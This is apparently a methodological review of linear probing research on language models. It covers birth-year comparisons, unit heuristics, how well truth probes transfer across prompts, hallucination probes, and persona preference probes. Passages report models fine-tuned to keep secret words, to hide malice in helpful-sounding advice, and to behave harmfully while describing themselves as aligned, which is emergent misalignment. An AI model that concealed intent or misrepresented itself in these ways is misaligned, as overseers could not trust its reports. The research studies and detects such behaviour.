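This is a refitted cross-prediction, because the activations come from the comparison prompt and the targets match the answers to the direct one. The result shows that birth years are linearly readable while the model handles a comparison. Showing that they lie along the same direction as in direct recall would require frozen transfer from "When was X born?" Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, came closer to a readout comparison. They found that values decoded from a neutral sentence about an entity correlated with a model's pairwise comparisons, with rank correlations above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations.

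Latitude was about as readable as birth year by the 0.8 standard, yet the model could hardly compare two latitudes, so a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model can compare the values the probe decodes. Keeping only the correct answers doesn't help much, because many of them may be lucky guesses. If the model compared latitudes properly in 12% of cases and guessed in the rest, it would score 56%, and lucky guesses would make up 44 of every 56 correct answers, though the probe would still find the latitudes in the activations.

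### Flipping the answers

To test whether the model uses the decoded values, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activations for the second person only and checked whether the answers changed. They added a multiple of the probe's first direction to the activation at the last token of that person's name. If the model relies on that direction, moving Messi's decoded birth year from 1987 to 1960 should change its answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" from "yes" to "no".

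For births and deaths, this flipped many more answers than adding a random direction did. For latitude, the gap was small, which fits the near-random answers. The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. The effect peaked around layer 11 in Mistral and disappeared around layer 16 in both Mistral and Qwen2.5. Editing the activation at the name presumably stops working because the model has already copied the information to later tokens.

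This is the best evidence in the study that stored years contribute to comparisons, stronger than the probe scores. But the measure counts every changed answer, whichever way it changes. Moving Messi's stored year later should turn some "no" answers into "yes" and leave every "yes" as it was. If answers changed in both directions, the edit would be disrupting the model in some more general way, and the reported measure would not show this.

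A random direction is also a weak baseline. The side effects Heinzerling and Inui found suggest a stronger one, a direction fitted to some other numeric property, such as population. If edits along that direction flipped nearly as many answers, the model's comparisons might rely on a general representation of "more" and "less". The choice of edit could also have understated the effect, because El-Shangiti and colleagues used only the first component, whereas in the Popper example the fifth gave the most orderly changes in the answer. They also say that the results depend heavily on the size of the edit, which they did not explore fully.

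El-Shangiti and colleagues have good evidence that something correlated with birth year influences the comparisons. Their conclusion that the model extracts both values and then compares them is harder to support, because a quarter of the answers contradicted values the model had learned.

### What else could decide a comparison?

An experimenter can look for such contradictions without a probe. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models (1 billion to 32 billion parameters) for quantities such as river lengths and city populations, and then asked which of two items had the larger value. Comparing the numbers a model had given produced the right answer substantially more often than its direct choice did.

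Lehmann and colleagues looked for cues that might explain the choices: which item came first, which was more popular on Wikimedia sites, and which had a name that tends to occur in similar contexts to words like "longest". Popularity can point to the right answer, since famous mountains tend to be high, so they selected comparisons in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's stated numbers. Item order had the largest effect. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. For the smallest models, a simple regression on the three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

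The larger models were more selective, tending to follow their stated numbers when the two numbers were far apart and when they gave similar numbers under different wordings. They relied on the surface cues more often when their knowledge was unreliable. A cross-pattern score for such a model averages over comparisons that use the numbers and comparisons that don't, so it will rise if the experimenter chooses pairs with large differences. Reporting separate scores for close and distant pairs would show this effect.

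Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answered raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the stated numbers by about as much, which is less than one might expect. In a sample of the reasoning, Lehmann and colleagues found cases where the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it. In other cases, the model recalled different numbers from those it gave when asked directly, so its direct answers were a poor guide to the numbers it used.

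### Comparing quantities with units

A model can fail to form a common estimate even when it uses relevant information, rather than surface cues like popularity that have nothing to do with a river's size. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The textbook method is to convert both lengths to metres and compare 1.1 with 1.2. A model could instead weigh the fact that 110 is larger than 1.2 against the fact that a metre is larger than a centimetre.

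If both cues favour the same side, the shortcut gives the right answer. When they conflict, the answer depends on their relative weights, and the shortcut is least reliable when the lengths are nearly equal. The models in the study were accurate for large differences and much less accurate for small ones. This pattern alone doesn't show that they used the shortcut, since a model that converted units imprecisely would also be less accurate when the lengths were close.

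To separate the two explanations, Sasaki and colleagues used the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers to measure its preference for one over the other. They then tried to predict this preference from different sets of facts about the question. The table gives R-squared for these predictions on new comparisons of metric lengths for Qwen3-4B-Base, with all sizes on a logarithmic scale. In near ties, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

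| Facts used to predict the preference | All pairs | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the true lengths | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both true lengths, weighted separately | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between the numerals and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The first row is in effect a readout comparison with a perfect probe. If the model could state every length in metres correctly, and a probe recovered those answers without error, the difference between the probe's readouts would still account for only 69% of the variation in preferences overall, and 2% among near ties. An experimenter who sampled pairs across the whole range might take the 69% as decent evidence of a common estimate. But among near ties, where the two accounts make different predictions, the model's preference is almost unrelated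 to the actual difference in length.

The last two rows show how coarse the cues are. The exact differences between numerals and units are enough to work out the answer, but they predict the preference less well than knowing only which numeral and which unit is larger. Imprecise unit conversion could not easily explain this. It would cause mistakes on near ties, but there is no obvious reason for those mistakes to follow the larger numeral and the larger unit so closely.

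Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They trained a method to find one set of directions for the difference between numerals and another for the difference between units. They then replaced the numeral part of an activation with its value from a second question, and the unit part with its value from a third. Suppose the second question had numerals 500 and 5, and the third had centimetres on the left and kilometres on the right. The left numeral is 100 times larger but its unit is 100,000 times smaller, so the edited model should choose the quantity on the right. The answers matched such predictions more often than when the researchers swapped the two lengths on a common scale.

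However, swapping the common-scale lengths worked better than chance, so the models may represent the converted lengths to some extent and use them a little, alongside the cruder cues. The interventions also used 512 dimensions for each difference, far more than the single direction of a linear probe. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they compared a limited set of explanations and did not identify the full mechanism.

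These findings don't overturn the birth-year result, because years come in one unit and the model has to recall them rather than read them in the question. But they do show that a model can usually compare two quantities correctly without relying mainly on an estimate of either. A probe for the lengths could therefore be accurate but have little to do with how the model chooses.

### Magnitudes that the model fails to use

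In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the models had even more trouble comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. After seeing one worked example, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50% and 70% of the questions correctly. They could compare numbers in the same notation perfectly. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, got 94% of the mixed-notation comparisons right.

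Probes of the small models recovered the size of each number with high precision, and a separate yes-or-no probe at the end of the question identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. When the numbers were close, the yes-or-no probe was more reliable than comparing the two decoded sizes, which suggests that the models had already compared the numbers to some degree.

The worked example explains some of the poor answers. Llama 2 7B chose whichever position had held the correct answer in the example, and swapping the example's two numbers made it switch to the other position. Its answers therefore didn't depend on the numbers' sizes, so no probe could predict them from size, and a readout comparison would score close to zero however well the model represents the numbers. Adding more examples, with the correct position alternating, removed this bias in some of the models and raised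 accuracy in all of them.

The probes had an advantage over the models, since they learned the task from 8,000 training questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on those questions, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Also training them to make the larger number easier for a probe to identify raised it to 95%, though Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. Training them to make the sizes easier to decode didn't help, presumably because the sizes were already so easy to decode. The models' errors seem to arise somewhere between representing the sizes and producing the answer.

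This failure differs from the one with units, where the model's preferences were highly predictable from something other than the converted quantity. Here, several models had accurate estimates of both numbers, and even of which was larger, but didn't use them reliably when asked. The paper acknowledges that it did not edit activations during a comparison and so cannot show what the models do with the sizes they represent.

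### Questions, continuations and natural text

Even without a comparison, the form of a prompt affects what a probe can read. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) studied how Llama models represent 50 chemical elements. They wrote 11 questions, such as "What is the group of Mg?", and 11 unfinished sentences, such as "The group of Mg is". In the later layers, probes at the final token recovered the group (an element's column in the periodic table) much less well from questions than from unfinished sentences, and the gap grew with depth.

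A likely reason is that the next word differs. After the unfinished sentence, the model must produce the number immediately. After the question, it typically begins with "The", so the number is less necessary in the last layers at that position. The drop was larger in smaller models. An experimenter who compared the two patterns only near the output could conclude that the model represents the group under only one wording, when the main difference is how soon it must produce the number.

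Lei and Cooper also tried to predict an element's group from prompts about its atomic number. In the early and middle layers, this worked about as well as using prompts about the group, but in the later layers the score fell sharply. The middle layers apparently contain related facts about an element besides the one requested. This was again a refitted cross-prediction, with true values as targets.

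Their interventions raise a further problem for linear probes. The researchers replaced the model's activation for an element with one calculated from its place in the periodic table. When they arranged the elements along a straight line by atomic number, the model's answer was within 2 of the correct atomic number for 38% of elements. A spiral that also accounted for the element's group raised this to 72%, while a line with the elements in shuffled order gave 10%. A straight line captures the general order but loses much of the detail, which comparisons between close values may depend on.

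Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around this sort of curved structure. The probe matches an activation to a whole number from 0 to 999, using sine waves whose frequencies it learns from the data. In most layers of six models, it identified numbers, including ones it had not seen in training, with more than 80% accuracy in ordinary text on subjects such as medicine and cooking.

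They then applied probes unchanged to a different kind of text. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts did not work on natural text. Both sets of probes did well on new examples of the kind of text they were trained on. The success of the natural-text probes on arithmetic prompts shows that the two kinds of text share a good deal of structure, so the arithmetic probes probably failed on natural text because of their training data. A probe trained on only one template can rely on features peculiar to that template.

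The numbers in this study were written in the text, whereas a model has to recall a birth year. The asymmetry still matters for any test that starts from a single wording like "When was X born?" If a probe trained on that question fails on comparisons, the experimenter should train another on many different sentences about the same people before concluding that the model represents their birth years differently.

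## Does a probe still work when the instruction changes?

A frozen-transfer test for truth takes a probe that separates true statements from false ones under one prompt and applies it unchanged under another. Poulis and colleagues trace interest in such probes to 2023, when several groups found that classifiers trained on a language model's activations could tell true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell built one of these classifiers, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated statements. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark reported truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures, and Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negation by using two truth directions instead of one. Both 2024 studies gave the model statements without an instruction and looked at particular layers.

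### Bare statements and questions

Poulis and colleagues compared two prompts at every layer of four models from Meta and Google with 2 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt was a bare statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." The other put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They assembled nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and fitted a separate probe for each model, set, prompt and layer. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

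| Statements | Similarity of the two prompts' probe directions | Bare-statement probes applied to the question prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts: a city's country, the same with "not", or two such facts joined by "and" | Nearly orthogonal | Sharp drops in AUROC at particular layers, for single facts and negated facts |
| Counting: how many of two, five or six cities are in a given country | Low at first, higher in the last layers | Large drops throughout |
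| Arithmetic: sums with one, two or three operations | Low at first, higher in the last layers | Smaller drops, the largest for one operation at layer 12 |

The layer-12 drop for arithmetic matters little because the probe performed poorly there even on the prompt it was trained on, with an AUROC of about 0.65. A uniform shift in the activations can't explain any of the drops, since it leaves AUROC unchanged.

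The angle between the probe directions is a poor guide to transfer here. Probes for simple facts point in almost unrelated directions under the two prompts, yet they lose accuracy only at some layers. This can happen when true and false statements are far enough apart. Suppose, as an idealised case, that they form two clouds with the same spread in every direction and centres 20 standard deviations apart. Along a probe direction that has a cosine of only 0.1 with the line between the centres, the centres are still 2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the full distance between the centres is only 2 standard deviations, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.56.

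Simple facts do seem to be well separated. At layer 25, their truth directions account for 14% to 29% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 1% for counting among five or six cities. But the arithmetic statements are no better separated than the counting ones, and their probes transferred fairly well, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

### Before and after "Answer"

The two prompts differ in the question, the word "Answer", and the punctuation mark at which the probe reads the activation. Poulis and colleagues wrote further prompts to find out which of these differences changes the direction.

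| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low, and near zero for simple facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the truth question |
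| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the truth question |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made hardly any difference, so the final token isn't the cause. Removing "Answer" realigned the direction with the one for the bare statement, even though the question remained.

Another interpretation is that much of the apparent effect of the instruction comes from where the probe reads. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so adding "Answer:" doesn't change the activation at the statement's full stop. The first and third rows therefore describe the same prompt read at two positions. The probe's direction is close to the one for a bare statement at the end of the statement, but very different two tokens later, where the model has to produce its answer.

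The instruction's content has some effect, since a nonsense sentence followed by "Answer:" moved the direction less than the truth question did. Only the truth questions changed how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic did poorly on simple facts at layer 25 when given bare statements, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with three different truth questions. In the Gemma models, the clearest gain was for probes trained on counting and tested on simple facts. Changing the instruction can therefore make a model's representations of two tasks more alike, as well as making those of two prompts less alike.

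Four differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions. One was a question about whether the statement was correct, another about whether it was "TRUE or FALSE", and two about whether the model was able to evaluate it. These questions call for different answer words, so the common direction is unlikely to be just a signal to output "Yes". But all four prompts ended with "Answer:", which may explain as much of the alignment as the shared request does.

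Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' outputs. Their labels record whether each statement is actually true, so a drop in AUROC could mean that the direction has changed, or that the model judges some statements differently when it has to answer a question about them. The study also can't show whether the layers with poor transfer affect the answers.

### Why early probes get negation backwards

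The early-layer probes that reversed true and false on negated statements are a useful case because the wording changed by a single word. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for one with "not". Leaving out noise and a constant, suppose the readout is

t(a + pb)

where a is the strength of a general truth signal and b is the strength of a signal whose sign depends on the sentence's polarity. These correspond to the two directions that Bürger and colleagues proposed. On affirmative statements the readout is t(a + b), so a probe trained only on those statements can't distinguish one signal from the other. On negated statements it is t(a − b). If b is larger than a, the sign flips and AUROC falls towards 0. If the two are equal, AUROC is 0.5.

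Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. This fits the reversal in the early layers and its disappearance in the middle ones. It also suggests that the two-direction picture describes a stage of the model's processing, and that studying another layer would have given a different account of truth.

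Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity, but the product tp fits better. For these sentences, tp indicates whether the city and the country match. Polarity alone couldn't have separated the true training statements from the false ones, because all of them were affirmative. On negated sentences, the early probe still detects matches almost perfectly, but it fails to detect whether the sentences are true.

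If every statement were affirmative, a probe that read only whether the city and country match could transfer well between bare statements and questions, and the experimenter would mistake it for a truth probe.

### Three cases of good transfer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied hallucinations (factually wrong answers) on questions the model could answer. They selected questions that a model got right six times out of six, then put different kinds of text before them: a demand for accuracy, a plea in a character's voice, a story with typos about two students who only need to pass a test, or an ordinary request for help. With each kind of text, the models got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that were "truthful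 and meticulously accurate".

Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes at layer 15, at the last token of the answer, to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Probes trained with one kind of introductory text came within 5% of the accuracy of probes trained on the kind being tested. Yet the texts caused largely different mistakes. Of the questions a model got wrong with at least one of any two texts, it got 29% to 47% wrong with both. A probe that only detected a fixed set of difficult questions would therefore be unlikely to transfer this well.

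Question difficulty may still help the probe. If each text caused errors on a random 5% of questions, the overlap would be under 3%. The actual overlap is higher, so some questions are more prone to errors than others. The probe's training data may also have included some of the test questions, unless the researchers split the data by question.

A second success comes from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, for which Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to each keep one word secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". They trained some copies to give clues and others to refuse. The probes had to identify the secret word from the average activation over a copy's reply. The copy either gave a hint, faced an attempt to extract the word, replied with a fixed neutral sentence, or was prompted to think of the word silently. Probes trained in one of these four conditions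 transferred to many of the others.

However, each copy has only one secret, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy. In 48 of the 240 transfers tested at each layer, only the prompt changes and the five copies stay the same, so any stable signature of a copy would carry over. The other 192 are better evidence because they use different copies that hide the same words, though copies with the same secret also shared training text. Recognising the copy is a real concern because, in a separate test within a single condition, probes identified the secret with over 98% accuracy while the copies answered unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" The transfer test left that condition out.

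In the third case, the probes worked for one target and partly failed for another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on multiple-choice questions and applied them unchanged to a shorter and a longer version of the prompt. The shorter version dropped the instruction to reply with only a letter. All the probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

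Probes that predicted which option the model would choose were nearly perfect on the standard prompt and mostly lost no more than a few hundredths of AUROC on the shorter one. The model is about to output a letter at that point, so its later layers must represent the choice in a usable form whatever the instructions. Probes that predicted the correct option lost more, with average AUROC falling by 0.111, from about 0.93 to 0.82. For a second kind of probe, which used the similarity between each question's activations and those of 300 reference questions, AUROC fell by 0.081.

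Bakker and Louizos also tried similarity-based probes trained on other language models. These changed by only 0.011 under the shorter prompt, which left them more accurate than the similarity-based probes trained on the model itself. The information about the correct option must therefore still have been there. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that a model's own probes pick up features that are useful for one model and one style of prompt but don't carry over to others.

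### Harmful behaviour and self-description

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of bad data and asked whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour.

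The three models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice produced many harmful responses, and chose a description of a misaligned AI system over that of an aligned one in at least 96% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice also produced many harmful responses, but chose the description of the aligned system every time.

Weckauff and colleagues then looked for two directions in each model's activations. One separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and the other separated answers in which the model rated itself misaligned from answers in which it rated itself aligned. The cosine between the two directions was close to zero in every model. Probes for each property worked well on their own task, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.95 for harmful responses and above 0.9 for self-ratings from layer 8 onwards. Their results on the other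 task were erratic, and no model showed reliable transfer across the layers. The same probes did transfer between the six fine-tuned models when the task stayed the same.

Weckauff and colleagues, who call this analysis preliminary, suggest that separate directions could explain why some models behave badly while describing themselves as aligned. But the directions were just as separate, with cosines near zero, in the three models whose descriptions matched their behaviour, so the separation can't explain the difference between the two groups. A model's behaviour and its self-description can therefore agree overall without sharing a linear direction.

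This is also a much bigger change than a new instruction. The harm probe classified responses to questions about stereotypes and dangerous advice, while the self-rating probe classified answers such as a number or a choice of label. No item appeared in both tasks. The researchers averaged the activations over the model's response, which in the self-rating task included the words or numbers that stated the rating. A probe could do well on that task by detecting the stated rating, but a paragraph of medical advice contains no such rating.

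### Wording, task, layer or position?

The best evidence that position matters comes from reading the same prompt before and after "Answer:", which keeps the statement and instruction fixed. But Poulis and colleagues compared only the directions in that control, and their main results show that nearly orthogonal directions can still transfer. Scoring the bare-statement probe at both positions would show how much accuracy it loses when the position changes. The three studies with good transfer each kept the reading position fixed relative to the model's answer, which may partly explain their success.

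At a fixed position, the effect of wording varies. Changing the introductory text reduced the hallucination probes' performance only slightly, while dropping one instruction reduced the correct-option probes' performance by 0.111. Probes transferred best when they decoded properties of the model's own output, such as whether it had just given a wrong answer or which option it was about to choose. Truth and the correct option are facts about the world that the model may represent less directly. This pattern comes from only a few studies, and harmful responses complicate it because they are also the model's own output.

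A change of task alone can break transfer. Poulis and colleagues used statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by either two cities or five. The sentence frame, final token and layer were the same in both versions. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, as it would for two facts joined by "and", whereas five cities require counting. The five-city statements are also longer, which could account for some of the loss.

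Layer is the hardest factor to compare across studies. The drops for simple facts occurred only at certain layers, so a study of one layer could have reported success or failure depending on which layer it used. Simhi and colleagues read only layer 15, so their result may not hold at other layers. The choice of layer doesn't explain the poor transfer between harmful behaviour and self-ratings, because Weckauff and colleagues sampled layers throughout the network.

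None of these studies rules out that the activations for all items rotate together, which would lower frozen transfer even if the items kept the same arrangement. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate and remove such shared changes before measuring how far each item's representation has moved.

The evidence supports the claim that position and task can each change what a probe decodes, and that a change of wording doesn't necessarily do so. In the harmful-persona failure, the task, the items and the text the probe was applied to all changed together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A better-matched test could use another experiment, in which Weckauff and colleagues showed each model its own responses and asked it to predict how harmful a judge would find them. Applying the harm probe to the activations from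 those predictions would change only the task, keeping the responses and the property the same.

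## How can a shared feature be told apart from agreement between answers?

If a model's answers under two patterns agree, a probe trained on one pattern can predict the answers under the other even without a shared feature. For example, suppose the birth years a model states under pattern A correlate at 0.8 with item scores derived from its comparisons under pattern B. An accurate probe for the stated years will then predict the comparison scores too. To argue for a shared feature, an experimenter has to show that the probe's readouts predict B's answers better than this agreement alone would allow.

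### The correlation that agreement alone produces

Let f be the readout of a probe trained on pattern A, and rescale f, y_A and y_B so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the test items. The best straight-line prediction of f from y_A is then r(f, y_A)·y_A, so

f = r(f, y_A)·y_A + e

where e is the part of the readout that A's answers don't account for. By construction, e is uncorrelated with y_A. Multiplying both sides by y_B and averaging over items gives

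r(f, y_B) = r(f, y_A)·r(y_A, y_B) + mean(e·y_B)

If the readout carries no linear information about B's answers beyond what A's answers carry, the last term is zero, and the expected correlation is the probe's accuracy on A times the output agreement. For example, if the probe's accuracy on A is a correlation of 0.9 and the output agreement is 0.8, the expected correlation is 0.72.

Now suppose the experimenter observes 0.78. The partial correlation expresses the excess on a standard scale. It subtracts from both f and y_B whatever a straight line on y_A would predict, then correlates what remains:

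(r(f, y_B) − r(f, y_A)·r(y_A, y_B)) / √((1 − r(f, y_A)²)(1 − r(y_A, y_B)²))

Here the numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.36), or about 0.26, so the partial correlation is about 0.23.

The evidence comes entirely from the probe's errors, since e is the only part of the readout that can add anything. The test therefore becomes less informative as the probe improves. With a correlation of 0.9 on pattern A, the readout's correlation with B's answers could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. With 0.99, the range shrinks to between 0.71 and 0.88, and a perfect probe leaves no room for an excess.

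Some studies use the output agreement itself, here 0.8, as the threshold to exceed. When the agreement is positive, this is a stricter test than using the product, and the observed 0.78 would fail it.

Neither baseline is available when the model won't answer the second prompt. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained probes on comparisons that models will make, such as which of two emotions is more positive, then applied the probes to pairs of nationalities, religions and political views. Mistral 7B declined to make those comparisons, but the readouts ranked Europe above Africa and Christianity above Judaism. This is evidence that the activations associate some groups with positive words. It can't show which group the model would have picked, because there are no answers to compare the readouts with.

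Answers can also agree more than the probes do. In *Don't Ask* (2026), language models rated themselves on wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and a separate probe tracked each concept. For four of the six pairs of concepts, the correlation between the probes could not account for the correlation between the ratings, which was either stronger or of the opposite sign. Something other than the decoded features must have contributed to that agreement, such as a tendency to give similar numbers to similar questions.

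### Two explanations for an excess

A partial correlation of 0.23 could arise because A's answers are a noisy measure of an estimate that the model uses under both patterns. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which had a correlation of 0.49 only because both rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were a noisy measure of temperature.

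The same thing can happen with a probe. Suppose one internal estimate s lies behind both sets of answers, and that it has a correlation of 0.94 with the readouts, 0.96 with A's answers and 0.83 with B's. If the remaining variation in each is unrelated, multiplying these numbers in pairs gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78, the correlations in the example. About 92% of the variance in A's answers then comes from s, and the other 8% is enough to produce the whole excess. On this explanation, the readouts' correlation with B's answers exceeds the product because the readouts track s in a way that A's answers don't fully capture, so the excess supports a shared feature.

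The other explanation is a third variable. Lehmann and colleagues found that the popularity of two items can sway a model's comparisons between them. If the famous people in a dataset tend to be more recent, a probe trained on birth years might also pick up information about fame. The probe's errors would then correlate with the comparison scores through fame, even though no stored birth year had influenced the comparisons. The algebra is the same whatever s stands for, so it can't separate this explanation from the first.

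Averaging A's answers over repeats and paraphrases can help show whether the excess comes from noise in y_A or from fame. An excess caused by noise should shrink towards zero as the average approaches the model's stable estimate, while one caused by fame should persist. The experimenter can also measure fame and control for it, though a poor measure would leave part of its effect uncontrolled, as in the ice cream example.

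Westfall and Yarkoni show that a larger sample makes a false positive more likely when the control variable is noisy, because the leftover correlation is real and a larger sample detects it more reliably. In one of their cases, with 3,000 observations, modest correlations and a reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate was 16% instead of the nominal 5%. Probing studies often have thousands of items and much stronger correlations, so a tiny p-value on a partial correlation is weak evidence about which explanation is right.

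Researchers sometimes measure the excess as a gain in R-squared, which raises the same problem and adds another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) probed a model's activations just before it answered a question. The activations predicted the model's stated confidence with an R-squared of 0.39, and a separate measure called calibrated confidence with an R-squared of 0.58. For stated confidence, the activations added 0.27 to the R-squared beyond what calibrated confidence explained. For calibrated confidence, they added 0.45 beyond what stated confidence explained. The paper concludes that both measures are partial readouts of one richer representation of confidence.

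That may be true, but the two gains are weak evidence for it. They show that the activations contain information specific to each measure. Two unrelated signals in the activations, one for each kind of confidence, would also produce large gains. The experimenters refitted the probe for each target, so the two probes could have used different directions.

### Preferences under different personas

Gilg and colleagues made the clearest use of output agreement as a baseline, in frozen-transfer tests between the model's default behaviour (which they call the Assistant) and other personas.

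The tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests designed to make values conflict. The scores fitted to Gemma-3-27B's pairwise choices, which the researchers call utilities, contain little noise. In an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

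Gilg and colleagues measured preferences under fifteen candidate prompts and chose personas from different clusters, so that transfer between near-duplicates wouldn't inflate the results. The final set was the Assistant, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They measured each persona's utilities separately.

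For any other persona, the baseline is the correlation between its utilities and the Assistant's. When that correlation is positive, a probe that only predicted the Assistant's preferences could not score above the baseline. The table shows three cases where the preferences were nearly unrelated or opposed. The middle row comes from the earlier write-up.

| Change from the default Assistant | Output agreement | Frozen probe |
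|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B told to play the evil character | −0.146 | +0.243 |
| Gemma-3-27B told that it loves or hates a topic, such as cheese | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice | −0.14 | 0.25 |

Training on one of the seven personas and testing on another gives 42 ordered pairs. In all 42, the transfer correlation was positive and higher than the corresponding output agreement. The pairs aren't independent tests, since they share the same personas and tasks, but a consistent result across all of them is stronger evidence than a striking result from one pair.

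### How much does +0.243 show?

For the evil persona, comparing the observed correlation of +0.243 with −0.146 slightly exaggerates the result. If the frozen readouts carried no information about the character's preferences beyond the Assistant's utilities, the product rule would apply here too, and the expected correlation would be −0.146 multiplied by the readouts' correlation with the Assistant's utilities. As long as the readouts' correlation with the Assistant's utilities is positive, the expected value lies between −0.146 and zero, and it gets closer to zero as that correlation weakens. The safest comparison is therefore with zero. The observed correlation is still clearly above zero, but it explains only about 6% of the variance in the character's utilities.

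Noise in the Assistant's utilities can't explain why the correlation is positive. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero without reversing it, so a probe that tracked the Assistant's stable preferences perfectly would still correlate negatively with the evil persona's preferences.

But a third variable could explain it. Suppose both personas like clearly written tasks and differ only about harm, which the Assistant avoids and the evil character seeks. If harm matters slightly more than clarity, the two sets of preferences will have a correlation of −0.146. Under the evil prompt, the probe might keep responding to clarity but stop responding to harm. Its output would then correlate positively with the character's preferences, by as much as 0.65 if it tracked clarity perfectly, even though it didn't reflect the character's liking for harm. So it matters whether the probe's response to harm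 reverses under the evil prompt or only fades.

The earlier write-up gives another reason for caution, because in that experiment the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the preferences of the same character, a sadist called Damien Kross. The experiment used different sets of tasks, a neighbouring layer and a different token at the boundary between the user's message and the reply. The change of token probably doesn't explain the reversal, since these boundary tokens gave almost the same accuracy on the Assistant's own preferences in the later study. In the earlier experiment, a probe trained on a less extreme villain predicted the sadist's preferences well, with a correlation of 0.68, which suggests that the two characters shared something that the Assistant's probe missed.

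Gilg and colleagues also found that the probes stay biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 ordered pairs of personas that exclude the Assistant, a frozen probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the utilities of its training persona and 0.43 with those of the persona it was tested on. The partial correlations they report imply that two of these personas' preferences typically have a correlation of a little under 0.2. Agreement alone would then produce a correlation of only about 0.12 with the tested persona's utilities, well below the observed 0.43.

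After controlling for the tested persona's utilities, the correlation between the probe's output and the training persona's utilities was still 0.672. Gilg and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe reads more than a task's general appeal, because the control should remove any general appeal. But one persona's utilities are an imperfect measure of general appeal, so some correlation would remain even if the probe read only that, as it did with the heat ratings. The raw averages are better evidence. Each persona serves equally often as the one trained on and the one tested, so a probe that read only general appeal should match both about equally well.

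Training on more than one persona can reduce this kind of bias. With the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, using four personas instead of one raised the average transfer correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

### Does the response to harm flip?

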